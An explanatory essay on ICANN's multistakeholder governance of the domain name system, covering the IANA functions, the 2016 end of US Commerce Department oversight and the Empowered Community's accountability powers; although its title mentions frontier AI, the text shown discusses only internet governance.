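# ICANN's multistakeholder model, the 2016 IANA stewardship transition, and what they suggest for governing frontier AI

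## What ICANN coordinates and how it is organised

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a nonprofit corporation based in Los Angeles. It coordinates the identifiers that must be unique across the internet: domain names such as example.org, the numerical addresses behind them, and various codes that network software depends on. ICANN has about 430 employees and cannot make law. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and individual users take part directly in writing its policies, an arrangement called multistakeholder governance. Governments formally have only an advisory role. Until 2016, the US Commerce Department oversaw the technical core of this work under a contract. It then let the contract lapse, and ICANN's participants took over holding the corporation to account.

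Much of the argument about ICANN concerns how a private body gained authority over a worldwide industry and what limits that authority.

### Why there is one root

Suppose someone types www.example.org into a browser. Computers find each other by Internet Protocol (IP) addresses, which are numbers, so the browser needs the number that goes with the name. The number is in the domain name system (DNS), a directory spread over a great many computers, none of which holds all of it. The browser sends its query to a resolver, a server that does the searching, which in most cases belongs to the user's internet provider. If the resolver has nothing stored from earlier searches, it works through the name from right to left:

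1. The resolver sends the query to a root server. Root servers carry the root zone, the single top-level list of domains such as .com, .org and .br and of the servers that answer for them. The root server returns the addresses of the .org servers.
2. The resolver sends the same query to a .org server, which returns the addresses of the servers for example.org.
3. A server for example.org returns the address of www.example.org, and the browser connects.

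Resolvers store the answers they receive, for up to two days when those come from the root, so most lookups skip the first step. The root zone lists fewer than 1,500 domains. Twelve independent organisations publish it under thirteen server names, lettered A to M. In April 2024 they ran 1,843 copies of those servers around the world.

A resolver gets the addresses of the .org servers from the root servers, and those of the example.org servers from the .org servers. Nothing above the root can supply the root servers' own addresses, so they come with the resolver's software or settings, which may go unchanged for years. Whoever runs a resolver therefore chooses, in effect, which root to trust.

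*IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000), a short memo from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior internet engineers, makes the standard case for everyone using the same root. With two rival roots, two people who clicked on the same link could land on different sites. Neither would get a warning, because the DNS cannot detect conflicting definitions of a name, and the software treats the first answer it receives as valid. Rivals cannot avoid the problem by dividing the work. The memo gives the example of one authority assigning every name with an odd number of characters and another assigning the even ones. The two would first have to agree on that rule, and their agreement would make them a single system again.

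This is a good argument for one list and one set of rules for changing it. It does not establish who should keep the list, let alone that the keeper should be a private corporation in California. The constraint is also partly social. Anyone can set up another root, and a few people have, but a name that works on only part of the internet is of little use, and the alternatives have stayed tiny.

### The IANA functions and the trade in names

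Keeping the list is one of three clerical jobs that go together as the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, an institution whose origins go back to the 1970s. The staff who do them today work for Public Technical Identifiers, an ICANN affiliate. As the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards) divides them up, they cover names, numbers and protocols:

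- The names function is the upkeep of the root zone, for instance adding a new top-level domain or recording that the servers for .br have moved.
- The numbers function is the upkeep of the top-level pool of internet addresses. Large blocks go to five regional address registries, which share them out among internet providers and other networks in their part of the world.
- The protocol function is the upkeep of the registers of protocol parameters, the agreed values that software everywhere has to share. One such value is 404, the code for a missing web page.

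None of this involves deciding the rules. IANA's booklet on the functions lists determining what can be a domain name among the things the operator does not do. The IETF sets the rules for protocol parameters, and the communities around the regional address registries set most of the rules for numbers. ICANN has a large policy role of its own only for names, and mainly for generic names.

Top-level domains are either generic (gTLDs, such as .com) or belong to a country or territory (ccTLDs, such as .br). Each has a registry, the operator that keeps the database of every name ending in that domain. Verisign, an American company, is the registry for .com and .net. The public buys names from registrars, companies that enter the names in the registries' databases. The person or organisation that holds a name is the registrant. The regional address registries, despite their similar name, play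 no part in selling or registering domain names.

### From Jon Postel to a corporation

For much of the internet's early history, one researcher, Jon Postel, looked after these lists. He was a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles and later at the University of Southern California, and he told Congress in 1997 that the work began as a "side task" to his research, which the US Defense Department funded. No law gave him the job, but other engineers trusted him. When he began handing out country-code domains in the 1980s, he gave many of them to university computing departments that seemed able to run them.

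This informal arrangement could not last once domain names were worth money. By the mid-1990s one company, Network Solutions, had the exclusive right to register .com, .net and .org names under an agreement with the US National Science Foundation, and charged for them. In late 1996 Postel and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the IETF, set up the International Ad Hoc Committee to end the monopoly. Its members included people from two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization. In February 1997 the committee proposed seven new generic domains, with competing registrars under a council in Geneva. The plan failed because Network Solutions and many businesses opposed it, and because the US government, whose agreements underpinned the existing system, would not let the root pass to a body it had not approved.

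In January 1998 Postel asked operators of the root servers to copy the root zone from his machine instead of from Network Solutions', and eight of them did. US officials insisted that he reverse the change, and within about a week he did, describing it as a test. Voluntary agreement among engineers and government authority have both mattered ever since.

Two days after Postel's request, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published the Green Paper, a draft plan for privatising the system that drew more than 650 comments. The final version, the White Paper of June 1998, was a statement of policy without the force of law. The department invited the private sector to form a nonprofit corporation to manage names and addresses on the principles of stability, competition, bottom-up coordination and representation. Governments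 acting as sovereigns were to have no part in the management, though they could advise.

Postel and his allies incorporated ICANN in California on September 30, 1998. Postel, who was to be its chief technical officer, died about two weeks later. ICANN then had to satisfy critics inside and outside the Commerce Department, who questioned the membership of its Board, among other things. It revised its bylaws and, as InternetNews reported in *ICANN Passes New Bylaws to Answer Critics*, promised a globally representative structure, directors elected by members, and respect for each nation's sovereign control over its top-level domain. The department signed a memorandum of understanding with ICANN that November.

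### Authority by contract

No statute or treaty gives ICANN authority. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN "does not hold any governmentally authorized regulatory authority". The US government had no statutory authority over the DNS either, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016), a briefing for the US Congress.

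ICANN controls entry to the root zone. A company that wants to run a new generic top-level domain must apply to ICANN and sign a registry agreement before the domain is added to the root. Demand for entry is strong. ICANN charged $185,000 per application in the round that opened in January 2012, and another round was under way in October 2026 (CircleID, *ICANN Board to Review New gTLD Round Milestones, Root Server Governance*).

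The agreement obliges the registry to follow the consensus policies that ICANN's community process produces, including those written after the registry signs. This open-ended promise makes the contract work like regulation. Registrars must sign a similar agreement to be accredited to sell generic names directly, and they pass some of its terms on to their customers. Anyone who buys a .com name therefore accepts ICANN's procedure for trademark disputes, even if they have never heard of ICANN.

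The penalty for a breach is loss of the contract. In February 2007 ICANN began to withdraw the accreditation of RegisterFly, a registrar facing lawsuits over fraud. Critics thought it had acted far too late, with thousands of customers already harmed. ICANN had faced a harder test in 2003, when Verisign started sending people who mistyped a .com or .net address to its own search page, called Site Finder. ICANN issued an ultimatum, and Verisign shut the service down on October 4. Verisign sued the following February, arguing that ICANN had exceeded its authority, and ICANN's Board approved a settlement in 2006. Unlike a regulator with a statute behind it, ICANN had to rely on the wording of its contract with a much richer company.

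ICANN's bylaws also limit its powers. ICANN may make policy for names only where a uniform or coordinated approach is reasonably necessary to keep the DNS open, interoperable, resilient, secure or stable. It may not regulate website content or, except in emergencies, compete with the registries and registrars that its policies affect.

The rule that a generic domain needs a contract with ICANN has not always held for the oldest ones. The US government runs .gov and .mil without a contract. Network Solutions, which Verisign later bought, was already running .com when ICANN was created and did not sign a contract until November 1999, after negotiations that included the Commerce Department. ICANN therefore gained its authority over .com, the largest domain, at least as much through the US government's leverage as through its own.

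Country-code domains have much looser obligations than generic ones. Most were in the root before ICANN existed, many governments regard them as national property, and ICANN promised in 1998 to respect that. Their operators can join the Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO), one of ICANN's policy bodies, but membership is voluntary and they can leave at any time. ICANN may not make IANA services depend on membership, so it has given up the threat that gives its contracts for generic domains their force. The ccNSO's policies bind only its members, and national law overrides those policies. A member can also seek an exemption on grounds of custom, religion or public policy, provided the DNS would still work without its compliance.

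The regional address registries, by contrast, are ICANN's customers. The first of them began work before ICANN did, and each answers to the networks in its own region. Under the plan for 2016 that the Congressional Research Service described, ICANN supplies numbering services under a contract with the five registries, which set service levels and have a committee to review ICANN's performance. The IETF has its own agreements with ICANN for the protocol registers.

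ICANN has its loosest ties with the twelve organisations that publish the root zone. Its formal role is to facilitate coordination of the root server system. CircleID reported that in October 2026 ICANN's Board was still examining a proposed governance model for the system, which included a council that did not yet exist.

### The Board and the bodies around it

ICANN's Board of Directors has sixteen voting members and makes the final decision on policy. The bodies that fill its seats also write or comment on the policies.

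| Body | Who takes part | Voting seats on the Board |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating Committee | 18 voting delegates from the bodies below and the IETF | 8 |
| Address Supporting Organization (ASO) | The regional address registries and their communities | 2 |
| Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) | Country-code operators that choose to join | 2 |
| Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) | Generic registries, registrars, business and non-commercial groups | 2 |
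| At-Large community, including the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) | Individual internet users, through groups in five regions | 1 |
| ICANN's president | Holds the seat by virtue of the office | 1 |
| Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) | National governments and some intergovernmental bodies | None; one non-voting liaison |
| Security and Stability Advisory Committee | Security specialists | None; one non-voting liaison |
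| Root Server System Advisory Committee | Specialists in the root servers | None; one non-voting liaison |

The IETF appoints a fourth non-voting liaison. Liaisons can attend Board meetings and join the discussion.

The three supporting organisations each handle policy in their own field. The GNSO matters most because its policies bind companies through their contracts with ICANN. Registries and registrars hold a fixed share of the votes on its council. After the council approves a policy, the Board gives the public at least 21 days' notice and a chance to comment before it decides. The four advisory committees can comment on anything within their remit but have no legal authority to act for ICANN. The GAC has more power than the others, since the Board needs a 60% vote to reject its advice when no member government has formally objected to that advice.

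The Nominating Committee selects half the Board. Groups within the GNSO send seven of the committee's voting delegates, only two of whom represent registries or registrars. The ALAC sends five, and six other bodies, including the GAC, send one each. Registries and registrars directly choose only one director, because they fill one of the GNSO's two Board seats and its business and non-commercial members fill the other. Any undue influence they have over ICANN therefore does not come from filling the Board with their own nominees.

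Directors have a duty to ICANN as a whole, not to whoever nominated them. Government officials cannot serve as directors. Each of five world regions must have between one and five directors, not counting the president. Terms last three years, and a director can serve no more than three in a row. The Empowered Community, a legal association of five ICANN bodies that dates from 2016, formally appoints every director except the president, but it has to accept the names it receives. For example, when Alan Barrett's death left one of the addressing seats empty, the council of the Address Supporting Organization selected his successor, according to that organization's *2026 Extraordinary Selection to Fill the ICANN Board Seat 9 Vacancy* (2026).

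Individual users once had more seats on the Board than the single one the At-Large community now holds. In 2000, ICANN kept part of its 1998 promise of elected directors when internet users around the world voted five people onto the Board. One of them, Karl Auerbach, the director for North America, sued ICANN in March 2002 for unrestricted access to its accounting records, and a Los Angeles judge ruled in his favour that July. ICANN had dropped public elections from its bylaws by the end of the year.

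## How the United States gave up its oversight between 2014 and 2016

After ICANN dropped public elections, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency behind the 1998 White Paper, had more power over it than any other outsider. That power came from two agreements about the root zone and the other IANA functions. NTIA did not choose ICANN's directors and could not veto its policies.

### The powers NTIA held

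One agreement was the IANA functions contract, under which ICANN did the clerical work on names, numbers and protocols. According to NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016), NTIA first awarded it in 2000, without competition and at no cost to the government, and signed later versions in 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012. The last one ran until September 2015, and NTIA could extend it until September 2019. The other agreement made Verisign responsible for editing and publishing the root zone file. The National Science Foundation had signed it in 1993 with Network Solutions, Verisign's predecessor.

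Together they allowed NTIA to:

- decide who performed the IANA functions, by extending the contract, letting it lapse or giving it to someone else
- authorise each change to the root zone before Verisign made it, and each change to the public database of contacts for top-level domains
- approve changes to the way ICANN and Verisign produced the root zone

NTIA's only role in managing numbers and protocol parameters was choosing the operator. It could have refused ICANN's root zone requests, but the Congressional Research Service found that it never had.

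The contract mattered more for what NTIA might do at renewal. In 2011 and 2012 the government threatened not to renew it and reopened bidding instead of accepting ICANN's bid, as four states later recalled in the Arizona Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2016). ICANN won the contract back in July 2012. Many people in the internet community saw the contract as a backstop in case ICANN went bankrupt, failed at its job or fell under the control of one interest. But no statute required NTIA to provide that backstop, so NTIA could stop providing it.

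### One change to the root zone, before and after

Suppose the registry for .br wants to replace one of its servers. NTIA's slides (2014) describe the agency's part in the old procedure for such a change. ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016), a contract with Verisign, contains the new procedure.

| Step | Until September 30, 2016 | From October 1, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The .br registry sends the change to ICANN | The registry sends the change to ICANN, whose affiliate Public Technical Identifiers handles it |
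| First checks | ICANN confirms that the request is genuine and tests the new server | ICANN does the same through its affiliate |
| Authorisation | ICANN asks NTIA for approval; NTIA checks that ICANN followed its procedures and authorises Verisign to go ahead | NTIA has no role; ICANN submits the change directly to Verisign |
| Editing | Verisign runs technical checks, then edits and signs the file | Verisign may run technical checks; if it finds a problem, ICANN consults the registry and decides whether to proceed; Verisign then edits and signs the file |
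| Publication | Verisign puts the file on distribution servers, from which the root server operators copy it | Verisign does the same |
| Notice | Verisign notifies NTIA and ICANN, and ICANN notifies the registry | Verisign notifies ICANN, and ICANN notifies the registry |

NTIA mostly checked paperwork. Its staff looked at whether ICANN had sent each request securely, filled in the standard information, certified that it had followed its own processes and asked for authorisation. For a new domain or a new operator, ICANN also sent a report, and NTIA made sure that it was complete and free of errors. In November 2014 NTIA received 47 requests to change the root zone file, 30 to change the contact database and 22 to add a domain or change its operator. It answered every request within 24 hours.

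Dropping this step reduced routine scrutiny only slightly, but it removed the only party besides ICANN and Verisign that could hold up a change before it reached the root. Verisign cannot replace that check, because the 2016 agreement obliges it to process any change that ICANN confirms, even one that failed Verisign's own technical checks.

### Why NTIA acted in March 2014

On March 14, 2014, NTIA announced plans to hand over its role to "the global multistakeholder community". It presented this as the end of a process that began in July 1997, when President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the domain name system. The White Paper had treated the government's role as temporary, and NTIA now judged ICANN mature enough to do without it.

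This explains why NTIA was willing to leave eventually, but not the timing. The temporary role had lasted sixteen years, and in 2008 NTIA had written to ICANN that it had no plans to change the parties' roles in managing the root zone, as CircleID reported.

Other governments had objected to the arrangement for years. Brazil, for instance, could not change a server for .br without authorisation from NTIA, an American agency. The ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee's *Overview and History of the IANA Functions* (2014) records that some saw this as an encroachment on sovereignty, although NTIA never judged the substance of a request. The arrangement was also awkward for American diplomats, who were arguing in international bodies against giving governments more power over the internet while their own government held a power that no other had.

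From June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how widely the agency was monitoring communications. The disclosures made it harder to present the United States as a neutral guardian of the internet, even though the IANA contract had nothing to do with surveillance. Authorising edits to the root zone gives no access to anyone's traffic. That October the leaders of the technical bodies that ran the system, including ICANN, the IETF and the regional address registries, met in Montevideo and publicly called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions". NTIA's announcement came five months later. The disclosures probably affected its timing, but how much they influenced NTIA can only be inferred. Critics of the transition argued that the disclosures made this a bad time to give up oversight, because more countries were now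 likely to support intergovernmental control.

NTIA attached conditions. A plan for the handover needed broad community support and had to:

- support and enhance the multistakeholder model
- maintain the security, stability and resiliency of the domain name system
- meet the needs and expectations of the customers and partners of the IANA services around the world
- maintain the openness of the internet

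NTIA also ruled out any plan that would replace it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation. This condition was the most specific and probably the most important, because it excluded the United Nations agencies that some governments preferred and gave NTIA an answer to critics at home. The four principles left a lot to NTIA's judgement, and NTIA would keep its role until it was satisfied with a plan.

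### Two tracks and three communities

NTIA asked ICANN to convene the people who would write the transition plan. ICANN had an obvious stake in the result, and the work soon split into two tracks, one on the IANA functions and one on ICANN's accountability. The accountability track dealt with what would restrain ICANN's Board once the contract ended. NTIA insisted on having plans from both tracks before it would give up its oversight.

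A coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities ran the track on the IANA functions. In September 2014 it asked the communities that used each function (names, numbers and protocols) to write their own proposals by January 15, 2015, reasoning that these communities already made the policies and dealt with the operator.

The protocol community, working through the IETF, wanted almost nothing to change. It had worked with ICANN under a memorandum of understanding since 2000 and updated the service levels every year. It asked ICANN to acknowledge that the protocol registers were in the public domain and to remain bound, as it was under the NTIA contract, to cooperate if the work ever moved to another operator. The numbers community also kept ICANN as its operator, under the contract and review committee already described. Both proposals were ready in January 2015.

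The names community missed the deadline. The IETF and the regional address registries are separate from ICANN, so they could make agreements with it and enforce them. For names, ICANN both hosted the policy process and did the clerical work, so if NTIA left, there would be no separate party to contract with ICANN. The working group argued over whether to create an outside organisation to hold the contract or to trust ICANN with the function under stronger internal rules. It settled on a mixture and made its proposal conditional on the accountability track.

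That track had its own working group. Members from ICANN's bodies made decisions by consensus, and anyone else could join the discussion. The group tested its ideas against 37 possible failures, including insolvency, a Board that defied the bylaws and capture by one set of participants. It proposed new bylaws and the Empowered Community, through which ICANN's participants could enforce them. ICANN had promised regular reviews in the Affirmation of Commitments, a 2009 agreement with NTIA from which either side could withdraw, and the group moved those reviews into the bylaws. It left some questions, including human rights and jurisdiction, for after the transition.

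The work took longer than NTIA had planned, so in August 2015 it extended the contract by a year. ICANN delivered the combined plan on March 10, 2016. By NTIA's count, participants had spent more than 26,000 working hours on it, exchanged over 33,000 messages and held over 600 meetings and calls. These figures measure effort better than they measure how widely the work was shared. The names group had 19 appointed members and 115 other participants, which is large for a drafting committee but very small compared with the number of people who use domain names.

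NTIA, with help from other US agencies, checked whether the plan met its conditions, and a panel of corporate governance experts reviewed the accountability proposals. NTIA approved the plan on June 9. ICANN had adopted the new bylaws in May, and on August 16 NTIA wrote that it intended to let the contract expire unless there was a significant obstacle.

### A subsidiary, a contractor and the right to leave

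The mixture the names community chose became Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), a legally separate affiliate that ICANN controls. ICANN took over NTIA's role of awarding the contract, and PTI took over ICANN's role as operator. This keeps the people who edit the lists in a different organisation from the people who make the policies. A contract between a parent and its subsidiary is a weak safeguard, but the plan added others. A committee of customers monitors PTI's performance, and a wider review is required at least every five years, with special reviews in between if something goes wrong. ICANN's Board convened the first regular review in September 2018, and a second is examining the same issues, according to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)*.

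If PTI fails to perform and every other remedy has run out, the names community can have the work moved to another operator. The three communities therefore now share, in a different form, NTIA's power to take the functions away from ICANN. The IETF and the regional address registries rely on their own agreements with ICANN. The names community's route is harder because it must go through ICANN's own procedures, although the Empowered Community can overturn a Board decision on the matter if four of its five members agree.

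Verisign also needed a new agreement, because it published the root zone under an obligation to the Commerce Department. NTIA asked ICANN and Verisign in March 2015 to work out a replacement, and they signed it on September 28, 2016, two days before the IANA contract expired. Under the terms given in ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)* (2016), Verisign would continue to edit, sign and distribute the root zone file for eight years at a nominal fee. After three years, the community could require ICANN to transfer the job to another operator if it reached consensus through a set process. Verisign would then keep working through a one-year handover while ICANN held an open tender, according to NCUC's *Root Zone Management Transition Update*, a copy of an ICANN notice that the non-commercial users' group sent to its members.

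The community has not used this right. ICANN and Verisign renewed the agreement on October 20, 2024 for another eight years (Murphy 2024, *Verisign gets eight more years running the root*). Verisign and its predecessor have done the job since 1993, through every change in who supervised them.

### Opposition in Congress

Opponents in Congress feared that hostile governments or the United Nations would gain influence over the internet once the United States gave up its oversight. Others accepted the transition in principle but wanted a delay. They argued that the handover could not be reversed, and that an extension would allow time to see whether ICANN's new rules worked. Supporters replied that a delay would suggest the United States had never been serious about the transition, and would strengthen the governments that wanted to move internet governance to the United Nations.

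Neither the House nor the Senate opposed the transition outright. In June 2015 the House voted 378 to 25, with support from both parties, for more supervision of it. The bill, the DOTCOM Act, would have required NTIA to certify that the plan met its conditions and then wait 30 legislative days, but the Senate did not pass it. In June 2016 Senator Ted Cruz went further with a bill to forbid the transition unless Congress authorised it by law, which also failed.

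Congress had more effect through the budget. For fiscal years 2015 and 2016, it barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role. NTIA still assessed and approved the plan while the ban was in force, and critics quoted by CircleID (2016) called its August decision "a deliberate affront to Congress". The ban and the contract expired together at the end of the fiscal year, on September 30, 2016. A House committee had voted to renew the ban, but the temporary funding law of September 29 left it out. Government lawyers described the omission as an endorsement by Congress, which overstates it, because lawmakers had dropped the ban without voting to approve the plan.

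The transition also faced a constitutional objection. Only Congress can dispose of federal property, so if the root zone file belonged to the United States, NTIA could not give it away. Four senior Republicans put the question to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. An earlier GAO opinion, *Department of Commerce* (2000), had left it open. GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2016) concluded that the file was probably not government property, since nobody seemed to have a right to its exclusive possession or use. The government did own a right to have ICANN and Verisign perform their contracts, but letting a contract expire would not give that right away, and NTIA also had the authority to end the agreements early. GAO took no position on whether the transition was wise, and noted that Congress could legislate if it wanted direct American oversight to continue.

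### The states' lawsuit

On September 28, with the contract due to end in two days, the Republican attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued in federal court in Galveston, Texas, seeking an emergency order to stop the transition. Their practical worry was .gov, which their own websites used. They argued that without NTIA's approval step, ICANN could delete the domain, hand it to someone else or raise its fees. In an exchange of letters in June, ICANN had promised not to reassign .gov or .mil without NTIA's written consent, but the states considered the letters non-binding.

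They repeated the property argument, pointing to a clause in the 2012 contract that made its deliverables, including the "automated root zone", government property. They also made a free speech claim. Because a website that cannot be found through the root has almost no audience, they compared a place in the root zone to a licence to speak, and said the government could not leave such licences to a private body's unchecked discretion.

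The government answered on September 30, in NTIA's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2016). Its lawyers compared the root zone file to a telephone directory, a collection of public facts that nobody owns. They argued that the First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, and that giving up control is not a restriction. They also pointed out that the contract had never protected .gov as the states imagined, because it gave NTIA no power to regulate ICANN. This was a strong reply, but the lawyers overreached when they called the contract "largely symbolic". NTIA had treated it as a real source of pressure four years earlier, when it put the work out to tender.

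Judge George Hanks refused the order that day. Murphy (2016), in *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed*, quoted him as finding that the states had shown neither a substantial likelihood of winning nor a substantial threat of irreparable harm, and that what "might" or "could" happen was not enough. Hanks also saw a weakness in their evidence, since any past misconduct by ICANN had happened under the oversight that the states wanted to keep.

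The contract expired at midnight. The states withdrew their suit on October 14, according to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016), so their property and free speech claims never went to a full trial.

### What stayed the same

ICANN remained a California nonprofit corporation, subject to American law and courts. The participants' new powers depend on this, since the Empowered Community exists under California law and would go to a California court as a last resort. Governments that had objected to NTIA's role still had their more basic complaint about US jurisdiction. American law could already affect the root zone without NTIA's involvement. The ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee had noted in 2014 that ICANN's staff sometimes needed exemptions from sanctions before they could process a request for a country-code domain.

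The United States also kept .gov and .mil and its seat on the Governmental Advisory Committee, where it has the same formal standing as any other member.

After NTIA gave up its root zone role in 2016, most of its remaining leverage concerned .com, the largest domain in the root zone. The Commerce Department released Verisign from its root zone duties but did not end their 1993 agreement, which also covers .com and limits what Verisign may charge for .com names. ICANN has a separate .com contract with Verisign, and the two negotiated an extension of it to 2024 alongside the new root zone agreement. NTIA still had to review that extension, according to the notice that NCUC circulated. The extension's text, which Domain Mondo quoted, provided for further amendments if the Commerce Department's agreement with Verisign changed or ended.

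## The rules written to replace US oversight

When NTIA's contract lapsed, ICANN would lose the only outside party with real power over its Board. Under California law, the Board has final responsibility for everything ICANN does. The directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, and some nonprofits have members with similar rights, but ICANN had neither. Outside bodies chose most of its directors but could not remove them. California's attorney general can act against a charity that misuses its assets, but this power is of little use to people who object only to ICANN's budget decisions.

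Better rules alone would not have solved the problem. At the time, the Board could change any bylaw by a two-thirds vote without consulting anyone, according to CCWG-Accountability's *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016), the final plan from the accountability track's working group. The Board could have given the community a veto over budgets one year and deleted it the next. Some of ICANN's supporting organisations and advisory committees were also not legal persons, so it was doubtful that they could sue ICANN.

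### Members, one member or a designator

California law recognises two kinds of outsider with rights over a nonprofit's board. A member has a range of legal powers, some of which the bylaws cannot take away, including the power to dissolve the corporation. A designator has a legal right only to appoint and remove directors, and any other powers must come from the bylaws.

The working group's first draft, in May 2015, would have given membership to ICANN's supporting organisations and advisory committees. Commenters doubted that the whole community could take part, because some of these bodies would have had to become legal persons. The group also considered making each body a designator, but its lawyers advised that designators could not do everything the community wanted, according to ICANNWiki's *CCWG-Accountability Work Stream 1*.

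The second draft, in August, instead proposed a single member, a new entity that would act on the existing bodies' joint decisions, so none of them would need to become a legal person. The group thought the member's powers would hold up in court, but commenters worried about what else it could do. If it had the power to dissolve ICANN, no bylaw could reliably stop it from using that power. The ALAC withdrew its support for the membership model on October 18 (Domain Mondo, *ALAC Withdraws Support for CCWG's Proposed ICANN Membership Model*, 2015). ICANN's Board also opposed the single member. In a message that Domain Mondo published, the Board's chair, Steve Crocker, said the Board had the same concerns about a designator, which would also introduce a new legal structure.

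The group chose a designator anyway, but a single one with its own legal standing, which became the Empowered Community. According to CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 01* (2016), a draft with the lawyers' comments, the main reason was that a designator could remove directors, as the community wanted, without gaining a member's other powers.

The drawback was that the power to reject a budget would now depend on the bylaws. The group therefore made the bylaws that contain the community's powers fundamental, so the Board cannot change them alone. If the Board ignored those bylaws, the Empowered Community could replace it. According to the letter quoted in Domain Mondo (2015), lawyers advising the names community concluded that the Empowered Community's powers were "in some cases less direct" than a single member's but met the names community's requirements.

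This was probably a sensible trade. Hardly anyone wanted the power to dissolve ICANN, and directors who can lose their seats have a reason to take a rejected budget seriously. But the strongest legal remedy is therefore also a drastic one. By March 9, 2016, all six bodies that chartered the working group had cleared its plan, according to ICANN's *Current status of Chartering Organization and CWG-Stewardship approvals* (2016).

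### What the Empowered Community can do

The five Decisional Participants are the Address Supporting Organization, the ccNSO, the GNSO, the ALAC and the GAC. Each has one vote, so the ALAC, which represents individual users, has as much voting power as the GNSO, whose policies bind the industry. Under ICANN's bylaws, the Empowered Community has no directors, staff or property, and its address is ICANN's head office. Each participant acts through a representative, usually its chair, who must follow its instructions.

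The Empowered Community cannot write policies or budgets. It can:

- approve or block changes to the fundamental bylaws and the articles of incorporation, and any sale of all or nearly all of ICANN's assets
- reject budgets, operating plans, strategic plans, changes to the other bylaws, and certain decisions about Public Technical Identifiers and the reviews of its work
- appoint directors, and remove any of them except the president, either singly or all at once
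- ask the Board to reconsider a decision, start mediation or an Independent Review Process, and go to court to enforce its rights

The fundamental bylaws cover ICANN's mission, the selection of directors, the accountability procedures, the duties related to the IANA functions, and the rules for amending the bylaws. The majority of the bylaws are standard bylaws, which cover everything else, according to ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025). The Board needs a two-thirds vote to change a standard bylaw and a three-quarters vote to change a fundamental one.

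The bigger difference is that a change to a standard bylaw takes effect unless the Decisional Participants reject it, whereas a change to a fundamental bylaw fails unless they approve it. In July 2026, for example, they approved fundamental bylaw changes affecting the committee of IANA customers and the reviews of IANA's work on names, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026).

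Annex D of the bylaws sets the thresholds and deadlines below. The thresholds for recalling the Board and for community challenges come from the working group's 2016 proposal.

| Power | Needed to start | Needed to succeed | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to the fundamental bylaws or articles, or a major asset sale | Notice from ICANN that the Board has approved it | Three in favour, no more than one against | 30 days for a forum, 21 to vote |
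| Reject a budget, a plan or certain IANA decisions | One participant petitions and another supports it | Four in favour, no more than one against | 21 days to petition, 7 to find support, 21 for a forum, 21 to vote |
| Reject a change to a standard bylaw | The same | Three in favour, no more than one against | The same |
| Remove a director whom the Nominating Committee chose | The same | Three in favour, no more than one against | The same |
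| Remove a director whom one participant chose | That participant accepts a petition | Three-quarters majority within that participant | 21 days to petition, 21 for a forum, 7 for comments, 21 to vote |
| Recall the whole Board except the president | Three participants | Four in favour, no more than one against | 21 days to petition, then a forum and a vote |
| Bring a community Reconsideration Request or IRP | Two participants | Three in favour, no more than one against | Mediation must come before an IRP |

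A bylaw change that came out of a supporting organisation's policy process can be rejected only if that organisation votes to reject it. The forum can usually be held after the normal deadline to coincide with the next ICANN public meeting, but a forum about a budget cannot.

The working group wanted to make sure that no single participant could use a joint power, or block one, by itself. Two can block one, however. They can always do it by objecting, and where the threshold is four they need only abstain. If one participant makes a habit of abstaining, the other four all have to agree before they can reject a budget. (The threshold of four drops to three when the GAC has to sit out a challenge to the Board's use of its own advice.)

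The Empowered Community's most secure power is removing directors, because it comes from state law. Before taking office, each director except the president signs a resignation letter that takes effect automatically if the community removes them. If the Board refuses to accept a removal, the Empowered Community can go directly to court. But the other participants can remove a director chosen by the GNSO, for instance, only by recalling the entire Board. An interim board would then take over, for no more than 120 days under the 2016 plan.

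The plan also gave participants more access to information. Any one of them may inspect ICANN's accounting books and Board minutes, but generally not documents such as invoices. If three of them suspect fraud or gross mismanagement, they can have ICANN hire an outside firm to investigate and publish its report.

### A petition against a budget

Suppose the Board approves a budget that cuts live interpretation at ICANN's meetings, and ICANN notifies the Decisional Participants on May 1. An internet user in Brazil wants to stop it.

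1. Until May 22, anyone may ask a Decisional Participant to petition against the budget. The user asks the ALAC, which agrees and files a petition. It has to rest on a significant issue that someone raised during the public comment period on the budget. If nobody had mentioned interpretation then, the petition would be invalid.
2. The ALAC has until May 29 to win the support of one other participant. The ccNSO gives its support. Without it, the petition would have lapsed.
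3. By June 19, ICANN holds a forum that anyone interested can join. Directors and the chief financial officer are expected to attend. The forum makes no decision, but if the Board offers to restore the money, the ALAC and the ccNSO can withdraw the petition.
4. Without a settlement, the participants have until July 10 to vote. The ALAC, the ccNSO and the GNSO vote to reject the budget, the Address Supporting Organization objects, and the GAC sends no reply, which counts as an abstention.

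The petition fails because it needs four participants in favour and has three. If the GAC had also voted to reject the budget, the petition would have succeeded despite the objection.

The four stages take 70 days, and ICANN's financial year begins on July 1, so a petition could easily run past that date. In 2026 the period for petitions against the budget ended on June 1, according to a notice from the Number Resource Organization (2026), through which the regional address registries act together. A vote could have come as late as July 20. If the Empowered Community rejects a budget, ICANN can keep operating on a caretaker budget based on principles in the bylaws.

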